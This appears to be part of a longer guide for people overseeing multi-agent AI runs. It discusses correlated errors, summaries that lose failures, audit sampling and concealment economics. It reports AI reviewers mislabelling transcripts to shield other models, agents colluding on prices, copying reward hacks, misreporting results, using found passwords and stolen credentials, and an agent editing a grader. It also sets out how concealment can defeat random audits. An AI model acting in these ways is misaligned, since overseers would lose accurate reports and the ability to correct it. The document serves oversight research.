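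### Three recorders and one shared cause

Suppose three recorders each log the test of module 7, and each wrongly logs a pass 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are wrong together with probability

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or once in 8,000 cases. Now suppose that in 2% of cases a single cause, such as a faulty update, corrupts all three. They then fail together at least 2% of the time, or once in 50 cases. In general, if the shared cause occurs with probability c, and each of k recorders otherwise fails independently with probability q, then

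P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)qᵏ

If each recorder still fails 5% of the time overall, q is about 3.1% and the joint rate is 2.003%, roughly 160 times the rate for independent recorders. Testing each recorder separately wouldn't reveal the difference. A fourth recorder would reduce the independent rate to one in 160,000 but leave the rate with a shared cause at 2%, so the overseer would gain far more by removing that cause.

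Services that one company runs can go wrong for many of the same reasons. One administrator can alter all of them, one stolen password may give access to all of them, and the company has the same commercial interest in each. Copies of one model share their weights and training, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

In an Anthropic experiment, 30 agents on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop", a name nobody had suggested. In another experiment, agents that shared a job queue all tried to get ahead by flooding it with requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In both cases, the agents made the same choice without any agreement because they were nearly identical and faced the same situation.

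Different models make the same mistakes less often than two runs of one model do, but still far more often than chance would predict. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors in estimating quantities had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on each other than their accuracy suggests.

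Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel of reviewers. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.18 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The models are old, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. A test result is less ambiguous, but the formula applies to any panel whose members err together.

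### Agreement, habit and imitation

When two agents support the same false result, they may have colluded, they may have made the same mistake, or one may have copied the other. The result looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

Anthropic's pricing game is the clearest example of deliberate collusion. Between three and eight agents sold the same goods, with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. An overseer could find that agreement in their messages. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list, which left no messages for an overseer to find. The game shows that agents can collude, but it only covered pricing, so it doesn't show how often subagents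 would agree on a false test result.

Searching messages for signs of a plot can also miss deception by omission. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents, whose instructions did not mention deception, in a resource-gathering simulation. Even agents with fully aligned goals deceived each other in 28.65% of messages. When agents planned a deception, they usually carried it out by withholding information, and 61 to 93% of the rounds with such a plan contained no deceptive message.

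Agents that review each other's work can also start approving it unread. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) both study pairs of agents that each do a task and then check the other's. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the log is too long to send, so the rule requires a rejection every time. The agents earn 10 points whenever a verdict matches the work's true quality. In *PROVE*, the work is correct 87% of the time, so accepting it unread earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. In an earlier study with ten models, pairs began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs.

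Neither agent has to intend to deceive. Each learns from accurate feedback that following the rule lowers its score, and writes itself a note to relax it. After Cahyono told pairs from three models that the reward had stopped, they still accepted each other's work without reading it in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit in every case.

When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, pairs that had been colluding accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, without any penalty or monitor. This is the most useful result for execution records. Luo and colleagues instead trained a model to judge by the evidence it had received, and the rate at which agents approved each other's work without reading it fell from 65% to 1%. If subagents check each other in the payments run, each needs access to the other's full test output and enough room to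 read it.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied imitation in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade cheating, which meant writing code that passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

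When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The agents only needed to see the cheat to copy it, without agreeing on anything. When the cheating agent recommended its approach in the team chat, the number of agents who copied it barely changed (53 of 84, compared with 54 of 84 without the message). An "accepted" label made copying more likely, but rejecting the cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

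A warning from an honest agent helped if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no label, but 82% cheated when the record already labeled the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

These results show that the register of assignments and results could spread cheating. If subagent 3 rigs its test and the register marks module 3 as passed, any subagent that can read the entry and the code behind it may rig its own test too. The overseer can avoid this by letting subagents add results to the register but not read each other's until the run ends. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates don't predict how often cheating would start in an ordinary run.

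### Reviewers that side with the agents

An AI reviewer can protect the agents it reviews without communicating with them. For an Anthropic case study in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved mass surveillance, and others involved experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judges had to decide whether the model had complied, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

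The researchers told the judges that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such behaviour out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the "compliant" label would lead to the training, the rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Since the transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, the stated consequence must have caused the change. In some cases the judge acknowledged the refusal in its reasoning before giving the wrong label.

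This is deliberate misreporting by the reviewer alone, which had no agreement with the model it protected. The two shared an objection, probably because they had similar training.

A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but the model gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, the Claude judges still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls. An overseer who uses an AI reviewer should therefore define exactly what counts as a pass, avoid mentioning what will happen to the agents, and treat work as unreviewed if the reviewer declines to give a verdict.

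Judges from other companies mislabelled far fewer transcripts, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to find morally important, and a different set of transcripts might have led other judges to mislabel more. They also found an agent that secretly sabotaged a training run and reported success, and they warn that a sympathetic judge could then approve the transcript. They did not test such an agent and judge together.

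Other studies found that reviewers favoured agents when no moral question was at stake. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested took steps to protect another model without being asked. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded their peers accurately when they thought people were watching and changed the scores when they thought nobody was.

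Milder favouritism is also common. In *AgentLens* (2026), two judges compared coding agents from their own model families. Each preferred its own family's agent in 18% of comparisons and the other's in 5%. Half of this bias came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was, which matters little for a test result. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the names removed only about 8% of judges' bias towards their own work.

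### What each remedy can stop

An agent and its recorder can't collude if the recorder is a simple program that neither the agent nor the operator can alter. A program that copies exit codes won't favor subagent 7 or learn bad behavior from it. A program that counts the entries in the register will report 36 passes whatever the consequences for the orchestrator, so the overseer doesn't need an AI reviewer for that part of the check. A model or a person still has to judge whether the test of module 7 was adequate, because simple programs can't.

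Using models from different vendors mainly helps against shared error. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs that agents using models from several vendors had written from one specification. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from the same geometric mistake. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, because it removed mistakes that only one program made, though not those that most of the trio shared. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419.

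Diversity is less reliable against habits and imitation. When Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding pair with another vendor's model and kept the same reward, the pair was colluding again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that agents on small open models could pass cheating on to stronger closed ones. Some models resist, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in Hu and colleagues' tests an earlier Opus model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the overseer can't rely on one trusted vendor everywhere.

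A copy of the conversation at the model provider, like the ones that matched Dai and colleagues' ledger, stops an operator from rewriting the conversation afterwards. A record at the service that carried out an action likewise stops the operator from rewriting what happened in that action. Neither stops the operator from staging a run in the first place. If the operator uses a rigged test program, the provider's copy will be accurate, and only a rerun with the genuine program would reveal the rigging. The provider must also be a separate company from the operator. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI supplied the models, ran the tests and kept the transcripts, so its copies couldn't have served as an outside check.

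Public witnesses protect readers only against split views, not against any of the other four combinations.

None of these remedies detects agents that secretly agree on a harmful action and then carry it out. Suppose subagents 7 and 19 are also allowed to repair the modules they test. They agree over an unlogged channel that one will remove the limit on refunds and the other will switch off the alert for large refunds. Each makes its change, runs an approved test that covers neither feature, and truthfully reports that the test passed. Independent recorders, the model provider and every witness would hold matching, accurate records. The overseer could find both changes in those records, but would recognize the problem only by reading them together and asking why anyone would want both.

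## What summaries leave out

An overseer who read the records of subagents 7 and 19 side by side might ask why both had changed something about refunds. Most overseers will instead read a summary that the orchestrator wrote from other summaries. Any of these summaries can omit a failure, even if nobody means to hide it.

### Why agents summarise

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents doing office tasks, and their full histories averaged about 123,000 tokens. Forty such histories would total 4.9 million tokens, nearly five times the capacity of a model with a million-token context. Even if they fit, the orchestrator would have trouble picking out what matters, as Garg argued. No overseer could read that much before a release either.

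Agents also summarise their own work. When an agent's history nears its context limit, the harness has a model summarise it, discards most of the history and lets the agent continue from the summary. This process, called compaction, may cause a subagent to lose a fact before it writes its report.

### Three layers between a failure and the overseer

Suppose the payments run has five team leaders, each managing eight subagents. Subagent 7 tells its leader that a refund went out twice, and adds that the test data may be out of date but that it hasn't checked. The leader tells the orchestrator that seven of its eight modules passed and that module 7 has a test-data problem. The orchestrator tells the overseer that some test data needs updating. The leader reported a guess as a finding, and the orchestrator left out the module's number and the fact that it had failed.

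If each layer passes a failure on with probability p, the failure gets through n layers with probability pⁿ, which for three layers and p = 0.9 is 0.9³ ≈ 73%. If the losses were independent, all three failures would reach the overseer in only 0.73³ ≈ 39% of runs. But leaders that run on the same model will tend to drop the same kinds of detail, so the losses are probably correlated and the true figure would lie between 39% and 73%. For a single failure to reach the overseer 95% of the time, each layer would have to pass it on 98.3% of the time.

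The 90% is illustrative, but there is evidence that information about failures gets lost between agents. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on factual questions, such as the publication years of books. In some runs one agent searched the web itself, and in others an orchestrator sent each question to a subagent and received only its final answer. When a website refused access, the single agent answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly. Orchestrators answered 54% correctly when they had to delegate and 52% when they could choose whether to delegate.

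When a source refuses access, a single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent mentions it. In one case, a subagent couldn't open the World Bank's website and didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Telling subagents to report such failures brought only limited gains. Some of the gap between the two setups may have other causes, because the questions that met a refusal weren't the same in each. The models also date from 2025.

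A task can also change when an orchestrator delegates it. GPT-5 had to find the release year of a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met*, but told its subagent to look up a song of that name. The subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* lists a similar failure, in which an agent omits, changes or broadens a constraint when it delegates. In the payments run, a subagent could run the wrong test and truthfully report that it passed.

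### How true sentences mislead

An orchestrator can give the overseer a false impression without writing a false sentence. The table shows five ways to do this in the payments run, assuming 50 checks per test and one failed check in each failed test.

| Method | Sentence in the report | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | "The tests of modules 8 to 18 and 32 to 40 all passed." | The two ranges skip every module with a problem. |
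| Averaging | "Of all completed checks, 99.8% passed." | One failed check guards against paying a refund twice, and module 26 isn't in the figure. |
| Vague wording | "A few modules need follow-up." | Three tests failed and one never finished. |
| Lost uncertainty | "Module 12 passed." | Subagent 12 couldn't reach the exchange-rate service, used a saved rate and advised a second run. |
| The agent's own view | "Subagent 22 resolved an access problem and completed its test." | It used an administrator's password that it had found in another workspace. |

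Software that checks each claim against its records would accept most of these sentences, because they are accurate. Subagent 22's case is especially hard to catch because, if its messages describe the password as a solution, a model that summarises them will probably do the same.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) gives a real example of vague wording. An agent wrote one script that stood in for a database program and another that tested its change with and without a password. Its report mentioned the stand-in and an end-to-end check, but not what each script did. A reviewer may not have needed those details, but couldn't tell from the report which cases the agent tested. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* adds that even when a task succeeds, the report may misdescribe what the agent saw or what its files contain.

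### How much a summary loses

The closest measurement to the overseer's problem comes from finance. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini compress 300 sections of large companies' quarterly filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models read either the original or the summary and judged whether the outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish. Reading the summary instead of the original changed the decision in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7% when the models read the original a second time.

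The summaries were fluent and factually plausible, but they had lost context. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings and 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers put the missing context back, 37% of the changed decisions reverted to the original. Adding the same number of other omitted facts reversed only 16 to 19%. An orchestrator that turns 4.9 million tokens into a one-page report compresses its source far more than these summaries did.

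A model may report that information is missing from a summary, but only if someone asks about it. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a summary reduced 2,000 facts about drugs to about 1/37 of their length. Claude could then answer 8 of 20 questions, and for the other 12 it reported that the information was gone. But an overseer who doesn't know that module 7 failed has no reason to ask about it.

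Chen and colleagues measured how well an agent can work from a summary. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had completed in all three trials. For each task, they stopped a successful run partway and had one of 12 models compress the history to a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary. On average it completed 56.7% of the tasks, and with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12, it completed 68.5%. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so that limit may have caused some of the failures.

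The loss depended on where else the information was stored. When the compression came late in a run instead of early, the success rate rose from 64% to 86% on programming tasks and fell from 53% to 35% on web searches. Progress on a programming task is saved in the files, while the evidence from a web search exists only in the history. In the payments run, the test server's log would still show that module 7 failed, but subagent 12's doubts about the saved exchange rate could be lost.

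The summaries also presented guesses as conclusions, as the team leader did with module 7. Chen and colleagues found this error in 57% of the runs that ended too early and 46% of those that ran out of actions.

Summaries also easily omit instructions about how to work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) examined 44 real programming sessions in which users had set 269 requirements. The next summary omitted 19% of them according to one AI judge, and 24.5% according to a second. It omitted 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone, such as "Don't change the tests." A subagent that has lost this instruction may change a test and not report it.

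Summaries sometimes contain things that never happened. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the summaries that two small open models wrote for themselves. Between 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries included a permission that the agent didn't have. In one run, a manager approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary included only the approval and a condition attached to it. The agent made the change in two of four repeats, and in none when Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral text. Across 120 runs, such replacements cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7, though the effect was smaller in a later set.

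Chu also cites a more worrying report from OpenAI. During the training of two models, 2.15% and 0.27% of their summaries were flagged for containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI says better grading reduced the rate in later training.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave a 195-word news article with 26 marked details to an agent running on Gemini 3.0 Flash. The agent had to share the important parts with the next agent, and so on for 100 steps. Over 100 repeats, an average of 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. A last agent, which wrote for a human reader, restored almost nothing.

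In an experiment that repeatedly summarized a single article, the name of the city always survived, but about half of the hedges disappeared at each step. At that rate, three layers of summaries would leave about an eighth of them. Percentages and quotations lasted only slightly longer than hedges. A table of test results might lose less, since the experiment used only one article and an instruction that invites shortening.

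Relaying a text repeatedly can make it sound more or less certain, depending on how certain it sounded at first. Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely sure. The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and all ten ended up near 4.4. After enough layers, reports about a module that fails every time and one that may have passed could therefore sound about equally doubtful. People who read relayed texts rated them as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts, so an overseer can't rely on a report's tone to notice what is missing.

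A later summary also can't restore what an earlier one dropped. Salle and colleagues gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. Although the agents were prompted to keep such constraints in each summary, the first summary left out an average of 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped far fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex. The cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so the lost rules don't explain it.

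*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mostly used repeated translation, found that stricter prompts and less random output reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

### Links from claims to evidence

One remedy is to link each sentence of a report to the log entries behind it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a system that does this in three layers:

1. A program copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results into a set of trace records, without interpreting them.
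2. An AI tracer groups related records into evidence nodes. A test command and its output form one node, and a file or plot gets a node of its own.
3. The tracer groups these nodes into phases of work, such as planning or checking, and adds labelled links. For example, a test run "produces" an output, a test "checks" a change, and a result "supports" a claim.

An overseer who doubts the sentence "module 7 passed" could follow its link to the test run, open the stored output and see the failure.

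Kim and colleagues tried the system on an agent that added a function to a software library. The first version passed its tests. The agent then noticed that the library treats missing data differently, fixed the function and ran a second test. In its final message, the agent mentioned a single passing run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. This was one of two demonstrations, and the researchers didn't measure how often links are wrong or whether the graph helps reviewers find errors.

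The tracer's groups and links can be incomplete or wrong. Judging whether evidence supports a statement is hard even for a careful model. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), AI annotators traced 44 failed runs and judged whether earlier outputs supported the summary entry that led to the failure. A second round of annotation agreed with the first on 40 of the 44. A reader of the graph may also overrate the evidence, as the models that read Dai and colleagues' records did.

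Omission is a bigger problem, because a report that never mentions module 26 has no sentence that could link to its test results. A program could list every failed or unfinished test that no sentence links to. This would reveal omissions but not vague wording, since "a few modules need follow-up" could link to all four problem modules.

### Fields that no agent can leave blank

The overseer can require each subagent to fill in a form instead of writing free text. The form would have fields for the outcome, the exit code, the number of runs, any change to the test and any remaining doubts. A program would reject forms with blank fields, and the team leaders and orchestrator would have to pass the forms on unchanged.

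The one-word statuses in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* are a simple version of such a form. That system treats a malformed report as an error and always sends the user any report that the job is impossible. If a form never arrives, as with subagent 26, the register of assignments will show that it is missing.

Agents can still fill in a field falsely, or write "none" in the doubts field without having looked for any. Rigid formats can encourage this. Guo and colleagues' agents hid fewer failures once they no longer had to answer in a fixed format. The form should therefore accept "unknown" as an outcome.

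Training may make the answers more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a separate report that the model writes after its main answer. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and nothing the model admits there counts against the main answer. Models often confessed to behaviour that the main answer had hidden. Confessions failed mostly because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. A subagent that ran the wrong test without noticing could not confess to it.

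### A second summary by another model

Lee and colleagues tested whether a second model helps. The table gives the percentage of decisions that differed from those based on the original text.

| What the decision model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| One summary | 31.5 | 24.9 |
| One summary, with instructions to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2 | 22.1 |
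| A merger of two models' summaries | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| One of two models' summaries, chosen by an agent that checked their differences against the original | 19.5 | 19.9 |

The last method did best, but on filings most of the improvement came from asking for caveats. That takes one extra instruction, so an overseer should try it first. The agent in the last method could choose a summary but not edit it, because editing had made the summaries worse in early trials.

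Even the best method changed almost three times as many decisions as rereading the original did. The agent looks for disagreements between the two models, so it has nothing to check if both leave out module 26. Models from different vendors share many errors, which makes a shared omission more likely. The second model also has to work from the subagents' records rather than the team leaders' summaries, because it can't recover a failure that the summaries left out.

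### Failures that bypass the orchestrator

The most direct remedy is to send failures to the overseer without passing them through any agent. The register of assignments already receives every result and can tally the outcomes, so it could also send a list of everything that failed or never finished. For the payments run, the list would have four lines, one each for modules 7, 19, 26 and 31, even if another layer of team leaders were added.

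Deciding what counts as a failure is the difficult part. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments, websites refused between 13% and 20% of the agents' attempts to open a page, and the agents often found the answer elsewhere. A list of every failed action would be full of these refusals. Listing only failed assignments keeps the list short but omits subagent 12, whose test passed using a saved exchange rate.

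A reasonable compromise is to list failed assignments along with a few events that always matter, such as a change to a test, the use of a password the assignment didn't include, or a missing service. The list would then include subagents 12 and 22. It would still miss false passes and anything nobody thought to specify. For example, it would omit the changes to the refund limit and the refund alert if both subagents had permission to make them.

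The orchestrator can also explain a failure away. If it describes the four entries as known problems with the test data, a busy overseer may accept that and approve the release. It is safer to read the list first and then ask for evidence for each explanation.

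## The cost of reviewing the records

An overseer who wants evidence for the orchestrator's explanations has to open the records, and this is most of the work of verification. Making the records takes little time. In the negotiation experiment, registration and receipts together took less than half a millisecond per run, and *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) reports that signing and checking every action added under 6.5% to an agent's running time. The records also need little storage. Forty histories of 123,000 tokens each, the average length in the office tasks described earlier, take up about 20 megabytes.

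Those same histories contain roughly 3.7 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 245 hours, or six working weeks, to read them, not counting time spent interpreting them. An AI model can read them in minutes, but someone then has to check whether it read them well.

### What the July 2026 investigation cost

Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, faced this problem on a much larger scale. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Over six days they used roughly $400,000 in model credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. At that last rate, a model could process all 40 payments histories in under a second.

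The investigators themselves were the bottleneck. Their AI analysts, which often managed subagents of their own, wrote well over a thousand pages. Much of this was hard to follow, and it often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. A model rated every relevant passage from 1 to 5, and an analyst then read the top-rated passages and a random sample of the rest. For two of the searches, on joint projects and team structures, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis.

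Some of the analysts' errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst missed a large amount of data when it drew a draft figure. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which the investigators discovered only through follow-up work.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch any analyst lying, but weren't confident they would have.

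They thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. An overseer who uses agents to review the records for the same reason gets a second set of reports to check.

### How much a sample can miss

The overseer could read only some of the records. Suppose the overseer of the payments run picks 10 of the 40 at random. Four are bad, those for modules 7, 19, 26 and 31, so the probability of missing all of them is

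36/40 × 35/39 × … × 27/31 ≈ 0.30

The overseer would find no bad records in almost a third of cases. Reading 21 records would give a 96% chance of finding at least one of the four bad ones. Finding all four is much harder. Even if the overseer reads 39 of the 40 records, there is a 10% chance that the unread one is bad.

In a very large collection, the necessary sample depends on how common the fault is. If a share p of the records is bad, n random records contain at least one bad record with probability

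1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record, the overseer needs to read 299 randomly chosen records if 1% are faulty, or 2,995 if 0.1% are. If the overseer reads 299 and finds no faults, the fault rate is probably below 1%, but almost 100 of 10,000 records could still be faulty. The sample can show that a problem is not widespread, but it gives little assurance against a single false pass on the module that issues refunds.

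The calculation also assumes that the overseer samples from a complete list. An operator or orchestrator that supplies the records can leave out the bad ones, so the register of assignments is also useful for checking whether any are missing.

### False alarms

An AI reader can go through every record and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records have been altered, and the reader performs like Claude Sonnet 5 in the *Hearsay* tests, flagging 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones. It flags 49 altered records and 495 clean ones (5% of 9,900). If a person needs half an hour to check each of the 544 flagged records, the work takes 272 hours, and the other 51 altered records remain undiscovered.

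The table compares this reader with three possible improvements.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 49% of altered and 5% of clean records | 49 | 495 | 9% |
| Flags every altered record and 5% of clean ones | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Flags 49% of altered and 0.5% of clean records | 49 | 50 | 50% |
| Two independent readers of the first kind, who must agree | 24 | 25 | 49% |

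Even when a reader never misses an altered record, five out of six of its alarms are false, because clean records are much more common than altered ones. Requiring two readers to agree removes most false alarms but also half of the correct ones. Two models used as readers would do worse than the last row shows, because they tend to make mistakes on the same records.

Regulators who use AI to monitor companies have the same problem. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) concludes that when human reviewers are scarce, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Partial investment in AI monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterring violations.

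Newer models catch more misconduct, at least when it is visible in the log. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, gave five models agent logs that human reviewers at METR had labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models found nearly all cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats on a test, and about 80% of sandbagging, where it hides what it can do. All five caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the grader's scoring function to pass everything. Two further models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any of the logs when given METR's original prompt.

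Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not where it is important to catch nearly every case. The first part depends on how rare the misconduct is. If a reader flags a share s of all records, and its detection rate t and false-alarm rate f are known, the true share of bad records is

p = (s − f) / (t − f)

With the first reader in the table, s is 5.44% and the formula correctly gives 1%. But if the reader's real false-alarm rate is 4.5% and the overseer believes it is 5%, the estimate falls below zero. The same mistake hardly matters when misconduct is common, because a true rate of 20% is then estimated as 19%. For rare faults, the overseer needs a very precise figure for the false-alarm rate, which requires people to read a large number of clean records.

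### Agents that expect an audit

The analysis so far assumes that bad records occur by chance. But an agent that expects an audit might decide not to misbehave, or hide its misconduct better. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use an economic model to work out when each happens.

In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and decides how much to conceal the violation. The provider that trains the agent sets the penalty through the training objective and commits to a random draw that determines how the agent's work will be evaluated. The agent knows the odds and chooses the option with the highest expected reward.

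A simplified version needs five quantities. Let g be the gain from a violation, k the cost of concealing it, q the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit still finds the evidence, and S the penalty. Compared with the authorised action, the violation is worth

g − k − q × d × S

The provider deters the agent if this is zero or less for every available way of concealing. When d is above zero, that means

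q ≥ (g − k) / (d × S)

Suppose a false pass is worth 10 points to subagent 7 and the penalty for being caught is 100. If the subagent can't conceal anything, auditing 10% of runs is enough. If it can give up 2 points to disguise the record so that only one audit in five finds the falsehood, the provider has to audit 40% of runs.

Raising the audit rate by too little can reduce the share of violations caught. At an audit rate of 2%, an open violation is worth 8 points to the subagent and a disguised one 7.6, so it violates openly and audits catch 2% of violations. At 5%, an open violation is worth 5 points and a disguised one 7, so the subagent disguises its violations and audits catch only 1%. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some violations but leads the remaining violators to conceal more, so the share of them caught can fall. The harm they do to third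 parties can also rise.

A provider can set a much larger penalty S for an agent than is possible for a person. Raising S to 1,000 lowers the audit rate in the example from 40% to 4%. But a larger penalty can't make up for missing evidence. If subagent 7 can erase the record completely at a loss of 8 points, d is zero and it still gains 2 points, whatever the audit rate or penalty. The provider then has to raise the loss from erasure to at least 10 points or reduce the gain from cheating, for instance by giving credit to agents that stop and admit they can't do the task.

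Rare audits can therefore deter every type of agent in the model if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. An outside recorder that the agent can't write to helps meet the first condition. It makes a small random sample much more useful than its detection rate alone would indicate, because the sample can prevent false records as well as find them.

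The overseer can help with the second condition by drawing the audit sample after the run. If subagent 7 could give up 1 point to find out whether its run would be audited, it could cheat only on unaudited runs, and no penalty would deter it unless the provider audited at least 90% of runs.

Gans and Holden use these conditions to explain the July 2026 incident. The first condition held because evidence of the main violation survived the agents' known attempts to alter it. The other two conditions failed. The agents expected disqualification at worst, which meant they would lose only the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by an OpenAI model, so they lost nothing by trying to cheat. The grader was also fixed in advance, which made studying it worth the effort.

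This is a theory that has not been tested in experiments on real agents. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change what a model prefers, and that an agent may lose nothing by concealment if it uses the provider's resources. The payments company can keep good records and draw random samples, but it rents its agents and doesn't train them, so only the provider can set the penalty. No audit rate deters a subagent from reporting a false pass by mistake.

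### Choosing what a person reads

Programs should do every comparison that has an exact answer before a person reads anything. In the payments run, the register of assignments flags modules 7, 19, 26 and 31, and the list of special events adds modules 12 and 22. That reduces the reading from 40 records to six. Reading six full histories would still take about 37 hours, so each flagged module should have a link to the test output or command that got it flagged.

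Exact comparisons also raise fewer false alarms, though probably still some. The comparison with an outside ledger raised none on 84 clean GPT-5.5 records when it looked for added entries. The sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 3.5%, or nearly 350 false alarms per 10,000 records.

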